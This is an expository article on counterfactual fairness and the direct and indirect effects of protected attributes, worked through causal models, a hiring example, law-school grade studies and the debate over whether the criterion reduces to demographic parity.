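# Counterfactual fairness and the direct effects of protected attributes: definitions, uses in discrimination audits, and disputes over identification

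## Causal models, counterfactuals and a hiring example

A decision about a person, such as whether to hire, lend to or admit them, is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had their race, sex or other protected attribute been different. Protected attributes are characteristics that the decision may not be based on. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues named the idea and defined it mathematically in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). They used tools from causal inference, the branch of statistics and computer science that studies what would happen if some part of the world were changed. Discrimination audits mostly look for something narrower, the direct effect of the attribute, which is its effect on the decision when everything else it influences is held fixed. Neither counterfactual fairness nor a direct effect can be observed directly, because nobody can watch the same employer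 judge the same person once as a woman and once as a man.

A woman rejected for a job might ask whether she would have got it as a man. She may be asking about the same application, with the same jobs, gaps and references, and only the applicant's sex changed. Or she may be asking about a whole life lived as a man, in which her work history might also have been different. An employer who ignores sex but cares a great deal about experience could truthfully answer "no" to the first question and "quite possibly" to the second.

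The ambiguity is partly about timing. If a researcher imagines the applicant's gender changing at the moment of hiring, the applicant's education stays the same because it is already in the past. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) points out that one can also study the effect of gender from college onwards, in which case education and the job prospects that depend on it change too. Fairness criteria differ in a similar way. According to *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), counterfactual fairness aims to limit all effects of the attribute, direct or indirect, while other criteria allow it to affect the decision along some causal paths but not others. Specifying those paths requires a notation for them.

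### Graphs and equations

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. Here A is the protected attribute, the applicant's sex, and Y is the hiring decision. The baseline group is a0 and the other group is a1 (0 and 1 when A appears in an equation). An arrow from A to Y means that the employer may react to the applicant's sex. Sex may also affect work experience, M, which in turn affects hiring. A variable that lies between two others in this way is called a mediator.

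A confounder, Z, also affects the decision but is not caused by the attribute. It either influences the attribute or is only correlated with it. Suppose the minority applicants in a city are younger on average than the white applicants, and employers there prefer older applicants. The minority applicants will fare worse, but none of that shortfall is an effect of race. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) draws such a graph for race and hiring, with a direct path, an indirect path and several "back-door" paths, which connect race to the decision without being effects of race. Causal definitions of fairness permit disparities that arise through back-door paths, so a decision process can satisfy them even when outcomes differ between groups.

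Confounders and mediators can look identical in the data, but estimating a total effect requires adjusting for confounders and leaving mediators unadjusted. Comparing applicants of the same age removes a distortion, while comparing applicants with the same experience removes part of the effect. Removing that part is right when the question is how employers treat the application as it stands, but not when it is how the protected attribute has affected the applicant's chances over their whole life. In an example from *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, an audit that compares only people with equal interview scores can find no relation between gender and hiring, even if gender affected the scores.

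A causal graph does not specify how strong each influence is, but a structural causal model does. It has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and unobserved background factors, U, together with a probability distribution for U. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, build one for the well-known case of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. In their equations, a man applies to a science department with probability 0.7 and a woman with probability 0.5. The chance of admission is 0.1 for an arts applicant and 0.8 for a science applicant. These equations reproduce the 14-point gap exactly, although sex does not appear in the admission equation.

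Their graph still includes the arrow from sex to admission, because an arrow only allows for an influence, which may turn out to be zero. The analyst takes a risk by leaving an arrow out, since that amounts to claiming that the influence does not exist.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

To intervene on a variable, in this framework, is to delete its equation and put a constant in its place, leaving every other equation alone. The usual notation is do(A = a). The result can differ a good deal from what one sees by merely looking at people who happen to have A = a. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, show this with three linear equations. With coefficients of 1, 2 and 4 put in for illustration, they read:

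Z = U_Z

A = Z + U_A

Y = 2A + 4Z + U_Y

Here A is a numerical exposure, and the three U terms are independent with mean zero and equal variance. If we observe an A one unit above average, we should expect Z to be half a unit above average, because high values of A tend to come from high values of Z. We should therefore expect Y to be 2 + 4 × ½ = 4 units above average. If we instead intervene to raise A by one unit, Z does not change, so Y rises by only 2 units, and the other 2 units of the observed difference are due to confounding by Z.

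Counterfactual questions take more information to answer than observational or experimental ones. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged the three kinds of question in a hierarchy. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes its levels as seeing, doing and imagining. Whether women get jobs at a lower rate than men is an observational question, and hiring records answer it. How callback rates would change if someone assigned men's and women's names to applications at random is an experimental question. Whether a particular woman whom the employer rejected would have got the job as a man is a counterfactual question, because it combines what happened with a supposition that contradicts it. Similarly, whether an aspirin will cure a headache is an experimental question, while whether the aspirin stopped a headache that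 has already gone is a counterfactual one.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, data from a lower level leave questions at a higher level undetermined. More data of the same kind does not help. Answering those questions requires assumptions about the equations, and disputes over direct effects are largely about those assumptions.

### Computing a counterfactual

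If one knew the equations, one could calculate the counterfactual for a single person. Loftus and colleagues treat a person at a particular moment as one setting of the background factors U. An applicant's U contains everything that makes her who she is, apart from the variables already in the model. Her counterfactual is what the equations yield when U stays the same and A takes the other value. Since nobody observes U, one first infers it from the facts (abduction), then changes A (action) and uses the equations to compute the result (prediction).

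Suppose that scores on a hiring test follow the equation

Score = 70 − 6A + 10U

where A is 0 for men and 1 for women, and U has a standard normal distribution, so that it averages zero and lies between −1 and 1 for about two people in three. U takes in preparation, talent, a bad night's sleep and whatever else moves the score. A woman scores 74.

1. Infer the background factors. With A = 1 the equation becomes 74 = 64 + 10U, so U = 1.
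2. Change the attribute. Replace A = 1 with A = 0.
3. Recompute. With the same U, the score is 70 + 10 × 1 = 80.

If she had been a man, she would have scored 80. The average man scores 70, which would also be the average score in an experiment that set A to 0 for everybody. Her counterfactual score is higher because she actually scored ten points above the average woman, and the first step carried that difference over.

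The facts determine U exactly in this case. Usually they only narrow it down, so the first step gives a probability distribution over its possible values, and the answer is also a probability.

All of this depends on having the right equation, and data cannot fully vouch for one. Consider a rival:

Score = 70 − 6A + 10(1 − 2A)U

For men, this equation is the same as the old one. For women, the sign of U flips, so whatever raises a man's score lowers a woman's by the same amount. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, men's scores still average 70, women's still average 64, and the spread is unchanged. Test results cannot distinguish the two equations, and neither can any experiment that gives each person only one value of A. But under the rival equation, the woman who scored 74 has U = −1 and would have scored 60 as a man, which is 14 points lower rather than the 6 points higher implied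 by the old equation.

Nobody would believe the rival equation, but we would reject it because of a judgement about how talent and preparation work, which we cannot get from a table of scores. Loftus and colleagues point out more generally that different structural equations can agree on the outcome of every intervention and still disagree about the counterfactuals. They accept relying on assumptions that no intervention can test, because statements about fairness to an individual require them.

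### What happened and what a model predicts

A causal graph can end in a recorded outcome or human decision (Y), such as a loan default, a salary or a manager's choice to hire, or in a model's output (Ŷ), such as a predicted default or a résumé score. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) puts salary and predicted salary at separate nodes in the same graph.

Kusner and colleagues insist on the separation because the records used to train a model may reflect past unfairness. In one of their examples, a city wants to predict crime from arrest records. More arrests happen in neighbourhoods with more police, and race affects who lives there because housing was historically segregated. In those records, a Y of 0 means that the police have not arrested the person, who may still have broken the law. A model that predicted Y perfectly would reproduce the pattern of policing as well as any pattern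 of crime in the records.

Even an accurate record can have this problem. In their lending example, Y marks whether a client defaults. Losing a job makes default more likely, and the equation for employment contains two background factors, the person's qualifications and the employer's prejudice. A qualified member of the disfavoured group who meets a prejudiced employer stays out of work and then defaults. The data are correct, but a lender who relies on the prediction Ŷ still passes on the employer's prejudice. The accuracy of Ŷ does not settle whether the lender should do so.

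Ŷ and Y also differ in practice. An auditor can run a model on an altered application and record the new Ŷ, but cannot observe the Y that a hiring manager would have produced for that application in the same circumstances. Published work does not always distinguish the two, so it is worth checking which one an author has measured.

### The standard fairness graph

Drawing a full causal graph means deciding how every pair of variables is related, which is impractical for a file with thirty columns. Plečko and Bareinboim propose a template, the standard fairness model, that sorts the variables into four groups and requires assumptions only about the relations between groups. In a diagram of the model, the attribute A is on the left and the outcome Y is on the right, with the confounders Z above them and the mediators M below. Arrows run from A to Y, from A to M, from M to Y, and from Z to both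 M and Y. A dashed double-headed arrow joins A and Z.

The dashed line represents unmeasured shared background, which can make race and age correlated in a population without either causing the other. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) explains that adjusting for Z blocks every non-causal path between the attribute and the outcome, so the remaining association is causal. This holds only because the template omits certain links. For example, it has no dashed line between M and Y, which rules out a hidden factor, such as ambition, that both increases experience and impresses interviewers. The template assumes nothing about how variables within each group affect one another, so an analyst need not know whether prior convictions affect the charge or the reverse.

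Convictions and charges come from one of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. Race is the protected attribute, age and sex are the confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge are the mediators. The tool classified non-white people as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white people. The example labels the tool's classification Y, but by the convention above it is Ŷ.

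Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, apply the same template to large language models that employers use to screen applicants. They built 60,800 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, treating years of experience and level of education as mediators. Their outcome is the score that a model gives a résumé, which is again a Ŷ. They also class an applicant's name and address as mediators, whereas Plečko and Bareinboim give the zip code as an example of a confounder. If race affects where people live, an address penalty is an effect of race. If race and address are only associated, the same penalty is not an effect of race, and a causal test will not flag it. This is a weakness of the template, because both assumptions are plausible and the data do not show which is right.

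### The hiring example

The example used from here on is an employer considering men (a0) and women (a1) for a job. The only mediator is whether the applicant has relevant experience, and Y is the employer's decision. There is no confounding, so the example has no Z and no two variables share a hidden common cause.

| | Men (a0) | Women (a1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share with relevant experience | 60% | 40% |
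| Hiring rate with experience | 70% | 50% |
| Hiring rate without experience | 30% | 30% |
| Overall hiring rate | 54% | 38% |

From the rows above, the overall rate is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 percent for men and 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 30 = 38 percent for women. The group disparity, women's rate minus men's, is therefore −16 percentage points. Women's overall rate is lower because they have experience less often and the employer rewards it less when they have it.

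With equations that produce these rates, we can return to the rejected applicant. Let U_M and U_Y be independent background factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An applicant has experience if U_M is below 0.6 − 0.2A, and gets the job if U_Y is below 0.3 + 0.4M − 0.2AM, where M is 1 with experience and 0 without.

If a rejected woman has no experience, her U_M lies between 0.4 and 1 and her U_Y between 0.3 and 1. If her sex changed but her record did not, the hiring threshold for U_Y would stay at 0.3, and she would certainly be rejected again. If her work history could change too, she would have had experience as a man if her U_M is below 0.6, which has a probability of one third. Experience would raise the threshold to 0.7, and her U_Y is below that with probability four sevenths. Multiplying the two probabilities gives her about a 19% chance of being hired. For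 a rejected woman who does have experience, the chance is 40% whether or not her work history is allowed to change.

As with the test scores, these figures for individuals depend on the equations. Suppose the employer's impression of an applicant as a man were independent of the impression the same person made as a woman, so that each sex had its own U_Y. Every number in the table would stay the same, but the inexperienced applicant's chance with her record unchanged would be 30% instead of zero.

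## Counterfactual fairness as a criterion for predictions

The definition that Kusner and colleagues proposed is about predictions, so it constrains Ŷ and not Y. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person, every possible prediction y and every value a′ that the attribute could take,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | A = a, Z = z, M = m) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | A = a, Z = z, M = m)

The terms to the right of each bar are the facts about the person: her actual group a and her recorded confounders z and mediators m. They are the same on both sides, and we use them to infer her background factors U. The subscript A←a′ sets her attribute to a′. Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) is the prediction the model would give to someone with the same U after all the effects of that change are carried through the equations. On the left, A keeps its actual value, so the left side describes her actual prediction.

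The criterion therefore compares the prediction for each person with the one she would have received had her value of A been different. A weaker requirement would be that the average prediction stay the same if A were assigned at random, but Kusner and colleagues reject this because it could hold while half of the population suffered strong discrimination and the other half benefited from it. The criterion also does not compare different people who have the same record. In the earlier test-score equation, Score = 70 − 6A + 10U, suppose that a man and a woman both score 74, so that his U is 0.4 and hers is 1. A predictor based on U is counterfactually fair, although it ranks her higher. Using the score itself as the prediction would treat them alike but violate the criterion, because she would have scored 80 as a man.

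Counterfactual fairness concerns total effects, because changing the attribute also changes all its consequences. In the hiring example, a screening model that recommends every applicant with experience and nobody else fails the criterion. One applicant in five has a U_M between 0.4 and 0.6 and would have experience only as a man. The recommendation for these applicants therefore depends on their sex, even though sex is not an input to the model and has no direct effect on its output.

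A predictor can also be counterfactually fair when the protected attribute, A, has a direct effect on it. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, discusses an example in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) in which performance at work is M = −A + U_M. The predictor Ŷ = A + M gives one group an extra unit for the same performance. But A + M equals U_M, which does not depend on A, so the direct effect of +1 and the indirect effect of −1 cancel and the predictor is counterfactually fair. Counterfactual fairness therefore does not test for direct effects, which become relevant when someone judges that only some of the routes from the attribute to the decision are unfair. Kusner and colleagues sketch a path-specific variant for such cases.

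### Using only what the attribute does not affect

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to build the predictor only from non-descendants of A, the variables that no chain of arrows from A reaches. The proof follows the three steps for computing a counterfactual.

1. Infer the distribution of U from the facts about the person. Both sides of the definition start from the same facts, so they share this distribution.
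2. Set A to a on one side and to a′ on the other. This replaces the equation for A and no other.
3. Take any non-descendant of A. Neither A nor anything downstream of A appears in its equation, so for each value of U it has the same value on both sides.
4. If Ŷ is a function of such variables, it too has the same value on both sides for each U. Averaging over the shared distribution of U gives equal probabilities.

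A predictor may use the background factors U if it can estimate them, because they are not descendants of A. It may also use causes of A, such as the race of an applicant's mother when A is the applicant's race. Kusner and colleagues reply that anyone who objects to this should add the mother's race to the protected attributes.

A counterfactually fair predictor can also use descendants of A, provided that their dependence on A cancels in the final prediction, as it does in the red-car example.

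### The red car

An obvious way to make a model fair is to delete the protected attribute from its inputs, which the literature calls fairness through unawareness. Kusner and colleagues use car insurance to show that this can create unfairness where there was none. An insurer wants to predict accidents, Y. Aggressive drivers (high U) have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group (A = 1) are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. Let M measure how red a car is. With coefficients put in for illustration,

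M = 2A + U

Y = 10U

where the two groups are equally large and U has mean zero and variance one. If the insurer leaves race out and regresses Y on M, it gets Ŷ = 5M − 5. Substituting for M turns this into 10A + 5U − 5, so two equally aggressive drivers of different races get predictions 10 units apart. If the insurer includes race, the regression gives Ŷ = 10M − 20A, which is just 10U. The race term subtracts the part of the car's redness that is due to race. The predictor that uses race is counterfactually fair and the one that omits it is not.

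Ordinary regression works here only because race has no effect on accidents. If the outcome were Y = 10U + 3A, the same regression would predict 10U + 3A, and customers would pay for the 3A term. In general, one has to estimate U first and then predict Y from it.

### The learning procedure and the law-school study

Kusner and colleagues propose a procedure called FairLearning, which starts from a causal model that the analyst supplies. For each person in the training data, it draws several plausible values of the latent variables U given that person's protected attribute A and record. It then fits a predictor of the outcome Y using only these values and the observed variables that are not descendants of A. For a new applicant, it infers U in the same way and averages the predictions. The attribute and its descendants help to estimate U but do not enter the predictor directly.

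How much the analyst has to assume depends on the predictor's inputs. At Level 1, the inputs are observed non-descendants of A, so the analyst only needs to know which variables those are. At Level 2, the analyst postulates hidden variables that influence the observed ones with some randomness. At Level 3, the analyst makes the model fully deterministic, for example by writing each observed variable as a function of its causes plus an error term, and uses the error terms as inputs. Stronger assumptions let the predictor extract more information from the same record.

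Kusner et al. (2017) tested counterfactual fairness on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and scores on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affect all of the grades and scores, which left no inputs for a Level 1 model, since Level 1 allows only variables that the protected attributes don't affect. In their Level 2 model, Fair K, a hidden variable for the student's knowledge, independent of race and sex, influences both sets of grades and the exam score. For their Level 3 model, Fair Add, they regressed earlier grades and exam scores on race and sex and predicted first-year grades from the residuals.

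They measured accuracy by root-mean-square error (RMSE), for which lower is better. The error was 0.873 for a model with all the inputs, 0.894 for one without race and sex, 0.929 for Fair K and 0.918 for Fair Add. These errors are measured against first-year grades that the researchers considered biased, so part of the apparent loss of accuracy may come from not reproducing that bias.

The fairness check is less informative than the accuracy figures. To test the two ordinary models for unfairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that their own Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the data and used it to simulate students with a different race or sex. The full model's predictions shifted whenever race changed, and those of the model without race and sex shifted somewhat less. Neither model's predictions changed much with sex, because the fitted Level 2 model contained almost no effect of sex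 on grades or exam scores. Under these assumptions, Fair K is fair by construction. The researchers defend the approach as standard in machine learning, where simulations usually assume that the true model is in the family under study. That is reasonable for testing an algorithm, but it does not show whether the predictions would be fair to actual students.

A wrong causal model can lead an analyst to build an unfair predictor while trying to build a fair one. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects which car a person buys. An analyst who reverses the last arrow will treat the car as a cause of salary that race does not affect, and will use it in a supposedly fair salary predictor. In another example from the paper, only 10% of the people belong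 to the minority, and the fitted model omits the effect of race on education. The analyst then uses education freely, and each person's prediction changes with race.

### Does the criterion reduce to demographic parity?

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group, so that a hiring model, for example, recommends the same proportion of male and female applicants. Anyone with the predictions and group labels can check it without a causal model. Critics consider it crude because it doesn't constrain which individuals get the favourable predictions. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness, though more sophisticated, amounts to the same thing.

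The argument that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity assumes that the background factors U are independent of the protected attribute A, as causal models in papers on counterfactual fairness usually do. If a predictor based on U is counterfactually fair, women's predictions have the same distribution that they would have if those women were men. Since women's background factors are distributed like men's, this is also the distribution of the actual men's predictions, so demographic parity holds.

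*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for the Berkeley case when there is no confounding, so any valid test that rejects demographic parity also rejects counterfactual fairness. Admissions with a 14-point gap between men and women therefore fail the criterion even if the whole gap comes from applicants' choice of department.

For the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define the latent variable as its output. A new predictor returns this variable. The variable is independent of A because the original predictor satisfies parity, and by stipulation it does not change when A changes. The new predictor is therefore counterfactually fair and makes the same predictions as the original.

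They also compared six methods on the law-school data, including two simple procedures for achieving parity. The more general of the two finds a student's percentile within her own group and gives her the score at that percentile in the whole population. A small p-value in the table is evidence that the predictions differ between groups defined by race and sex.

| Method | RMSE | p-value for equal predictions |
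|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.881 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| "Level 1" (race and sex deleted) | 0.933 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| Level 3 | 0.908 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Parity recipe assuming normal distributions | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Parity recipe using percentiles | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The parity recipes were more accurate than Level 2, and their predictions were just as even across groups. Level 3 was more accurate still, but its predictions differed between groups. Rosenblatt and Witter also point out that the recipes keep students in the same order within each group, while the causal methods change that order. They consider a stable order more transparent.

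Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the simplest case, where the predictor uses only U and nothing confounds A, but the implication fails with other inputs. For example, suppose minority applicants are younger on average but race does not affect age. A predictor that uses only age is then counterfactually fair by the proof above, because age is not a descendant of race, yet its predictions differ between the groups.

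Silva's counterexample to the converse standardises a score within each group, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The standardised score has the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on how a person's score as a man correlates with their score as a woman, and no data can reveal that correlation. The two test-score equations from earlier show the extremes. The woman who scored 74 is one standard deviation above the women's mean, so her standardised score is 1. Under the plausible equation, she would have scored 80 as a man, which also standardises to 1, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. Under the rival equation, she would have scored 60, which standardises to −1, so the same predictor is unfair even though the data are the same.

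Silva argues that the proof of the converse mistakenly gives causal meaning to a mathematical construct. Calling a prediction a latent variable does not mean it would have stayed the same if the person's sex had been different. Rosenblatt and Witter had said they were free to choose the causal model, so their theorem is correct about what one can construct. But counterfactual fairness is of interest only relative to a model that someone believes, and under that condition Silva is right that the two criteria are not equivalent.

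Silva also disputes the experiments. He argues that the method labelled Level 1 is fairness through unawareness, which the original paper set out to criticise. He also expects some reshuffling of students' rankings, because the methods use different information and grades are hard to predict in these data. Neither side pays enough attention to the result for Level 3. Level 3 assumes that error terms are independent of race and sex, but in Rosenblatt and Witter's test the error term for the exam score clearly was not (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁸). If they implemented the method as its inventors intended, which Silva doubts, the data contradict an assumption of the more accurate of the two fair models.

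*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person's latent ability is independent of the protected attribute and can be recovered from the record. It treats everything else that affects the record as luck, which is drawn afresh in the counterfactual. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity at each level of ability, which is stricter than overall parity. In one simulation, ability raised a feature in one group and lowered it in the other, much as in the rival test-score equation. A method that enforced overall parity matched high values in one group with high values in the other, and its predictions remained counterfactually unfair.

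Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, ask which measure of group fairness corresponds to counterfactual fairness in a given situation. In their setting, a counterfactually fair predictor relies only on the part of the record that the protected attribute A does not affect. The corresponding group measure depends on how that part comes to be associated with A in the data, and they work out three cases.

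- **Errors in the outcome.** Race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one. Nothing connects race with the unaffected part of the record, and counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity.
- **Selection on the outcome.** A medical dataset contains only people who had laboratory tests, and both illness and social class affect who gets tested. The equivalent measure is equalized odds, which requires equal prediction rates among people with the same true outcome.
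- **Selection on the inputs.** A bank has data only on people who became its customers, which depends on their finances and their group. The equivalent measure is calibration, which requires that people with the same prediction have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group.

They checked this by adding a simulated attribute and each kind of bias to a standard income dataset. In each case the corresponding measure differed between groups by less than half a percentage point, while the other two differed by 8 points or more. The experiment also bears on whether fairness reduces accuracy. With errors in the outcome, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77% against 83%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (82% against 80%).

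The equivalences depend on strong assumptions. One is that A has no effect on the true outcome, so any association between them is spurious. This excludes the hiring example, in which sex affects the decision both directly and through experience. Another assumption, faithfulness, is that no two variables are independent merely because opposing effects cancel exactly. Silva's standardised score involves such a cancellation, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem. But Anthis and Veitch suggest enforcing counterfactual fairness with existing tools for group measures, and an engineer who adjusts a model until the groups match may produce the same kind of cancellation.

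### Recent methods for learning fair predictors

*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) establishes how much accuracy is lost by meeting the criterion. Suppose that the record determines U exactly and that U is independent of A. The paper proves that the most accurate fair predictor then runs the best unrestricted model on the person's actual and counterfactual records and averages the two predictions, weighted by the sizes of the groups. If the task were to predict the test score itself and the groups were equally large, a woman or a man with U = 1 would get the average of 74 and 80, which is 77. Every prediction would differ from the unrestricted one by 3 points, so the mean squared error would rise by 9. That matches the paper's general formula for the increase, which is the variance of A (¼) times the average squared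 gap between the groups at the same U (36). If the estimated counterfactual records are wrong, the predictions can remain unfair by an amount that grows with the error.

Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2025) extend the averaging idea to prediction sets in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*. A prediction set is a range of answers calibrated to contain the truth with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. They score how badly each candidate answer fits the person under every value of the attribute, then combine the scores so that the person and her counterfactual get the same range. The method needs no retraining and keeps the chosen frequency, with only slightly larger ranges. The fairness guarantee again assumes that the record determines U.

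Generali Lince and colleagues also adjust the output of an existing model. Their method ranks each person among members of the same group with similar ability, then assigns the average prediction that people at that rank receive across the groups. They prove that the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as much data, and that no method can learn the best fair predictor at a faster rate. On the law-school data, with ability estimated in the same way as Kusner and colleagues, the method's error was 5% above that of the unadjusted model, compared with 9% for Fair K, and it removed about 99% of the measured unfairness. A method that enforced only overall parity was equally accurate but removed 91%.

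All of these methods need a causal model or an estimate of ability. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this requirement. They trained a neural network on about 1.5 million artificial causal models to predict what the outcome would have been without the protected attribute's influence. The network can then make such predictions directly for a new dataset, provided the user specifies which column is the protected attribute. Changing race in the law-school data moved its predicted probabilities by less than 0.05, although the researchers had to assume a causal graph to measure this. The network also depends on the assumptions built into its training data. When another variable influences the protected attribute, it behaves like an ordinary classifier. Ma and colleagues, who developed an earlier method of this type, acknowledge that counterfactual fairness cannot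 in principle be achieved without any causal model.

Another response is to account for uncertainty about the causal graph in the result. Valério and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, repeatedly resample the data, infer the causal graphs compatible with each sample and with expert knowledge, and report an audited model's unfairness as a range. The method still assumes that there are no hidden variables. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) infers causal relations only between clusters of variables, which is easier than inferring them between individual variables. It also has a more modest goal, interventional fairness, which concerns the effects of setting the attribute across a population, not the difference between a person and her counterfactual self.

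## Controlled and natural direct effects of a protected attribute

Under counterfactual fairness, a person's work history can change along with her sex. Measuring how the employer reacts to her sex alone requires holding her work history fixed and deciding what to fix it at. In the hiring example, the direct effect of being a woman ranges from 0 to −20 percentage points across several defensible choices.

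Let Y(a, m) be the decision an applicant would get if her sex were set to a and her experience to m. Let M(a) be the experience she would have had if her sex were a. Y(a) is the decision she would get if only her sex were set to a, so that her experience would be M(a) and Y(a) = Y(a, M(a)). E[·] is the average over all applicants, which for a yes-or-no decision is a hiring rate.

### Giving everyone the same experience

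The controlled direct effect at the value m is

CDE(m) = E[Y(a1, m)] − E[Y(a0, m)]

The controlled direct effect compares the hiring rate if everyone were a woman with the rate if everyone were a man, with everyone's experience set to the same value m. The hiring example has no confounding, so both rates can be read directly from its table. If everyone has experience, the effect is 50 − 70 = −20 percentage points. If no one does, it is 30 − 30 = 0.

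A controlled direct effect describes how the employer treats one kind of application, so it would not change if more experienced women started applying. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) illustrates this stability with a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis. Its total effect therefore depends on how likely its users are to become pregnant, but its direct effect does not.

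An effect is direct only relative to a list of mediators. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization*, define a fair model as one that does not learn the controlled direct effect. They warn that any influence passing through a variable missing from the model is counted as part of that effect. For example, if women have more employment gaps than men, and an employer penalizes gaps but the auditor has no data on them, the penalty will look like a direct effect of sex.

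Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect need not give an indirect effect, because, as *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, a paper on epidemiological methods, points out, a controlled effect need not be part of the total. In the hiring example, the total effect is −16. Subtracting a controlled effect of −20 leaves +4, as if women gained from having less experience, while subtracting one of 0 leaves −16, as if the employer treated the sexes alike. One also cannot define a controlled indirect effect, because fixing a mediator never removes the direct arrow from sex to hiring.

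### Leaving each person's experience as it was

The natural direct effect fixes experience at a different value for each person, namely the value it would have had under the baseline attribute:

NDE(a0→a1) = E[Y(a1, M(a0))] − E[Y(a0)]

The first term is a nested counterfactual. It describes people whom the employer judges as women but who have the experience they would have had as men. Of these people, 60% have experience, so the employer would hire 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42% of them. If the employer judged them as men, it would hire 54%. The natural direct effect is therefore −12 points. It is also the average of the controlled effects, weighted by men's experience, which is 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 0 = −12. Pearl reads it as the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. He offers the definition as a literal translation of a US court's test for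 employment discrimination.

Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, trace the natural direct effect to *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992). That paper called it the "pure" direct effect, meaning the effect a treatment would have had if something had blocked its influence on the mediator. It also showed that randomising the treatment alone does not separate direct from indirect effects. According to Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, researchers then neglected natural effects for nine years, until his own paper gave conditions for estimating them.

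Pearl explains the difference between controlled and natural direct effects with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and aspirin may change how well the drug works. A patient might take aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug might work for him only in combination with aspirin. If we give him the drug but keep his aspirin intake at zero, as it would be without the drug, he does not recover, so the natural direct effect is zero. If we fix his aspirin at some positive dose, the drug helps him, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero.

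Pearl calls the controlled question prescriptive, because someone chooses the level of aspirin, and the natural question descriptive, because the patient's own habits determine it. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin during treatment needs the controlled effects with and without aspirin. A manufacturer who has found a way to prevent the headaches needs the natural effect, because patients will still take aspirin for other reasons and in varying amounts; the improved drug would not help the patient in the example.

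### Why the parts do not add up

The natural indirect effect changes the mediator and leaves the direct arrow alone:

NIE(a0→a1) = E[Y(a0, M(a1))] − E[Y(a0)]

In the example, the employer judges everyone as a man, but people have the experience they would have had as women. The hiring rate is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46%, so the indirect effect is 46 − 54 = −8 points. We now have four hiring rates:

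| | Experience as men, M(a0) | Experience as women, M(a1) |
|---|---|---|
| Judged as men | 54% | 46% |
| Judged as women | 42% | 38% |

The total effect is the difference between opposite corners of the table, 38 − 54 = −16 percentage points. The direct effect is the change down the left-hand column (−12), and the indirect effect is the change along the top row (−8). They sum to −20 rather than −16 because both are measured from 54%. Getting to 38% takes one step after the other, and after the step down to 42%, the step along the bottom row is only −4.

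Pearl's decomposition follows from adding and subtracting the bottom-left cell:

TE(a0→a1) = E[Y(a1)] − E[Y(a0)]

= (E[Y(a1, M(a0))] − E[Y(a0)]) − (E[Y(a1, M(a0))] − E[Y(a1)])

= NDE(a0→a1) − NIE(a1→a0)

The last term is the reverse indirect effect, from women's experience to men's, for people judged as women. It equals 42 − 38 = +4, so the formula gives −12 − 4 = −16.

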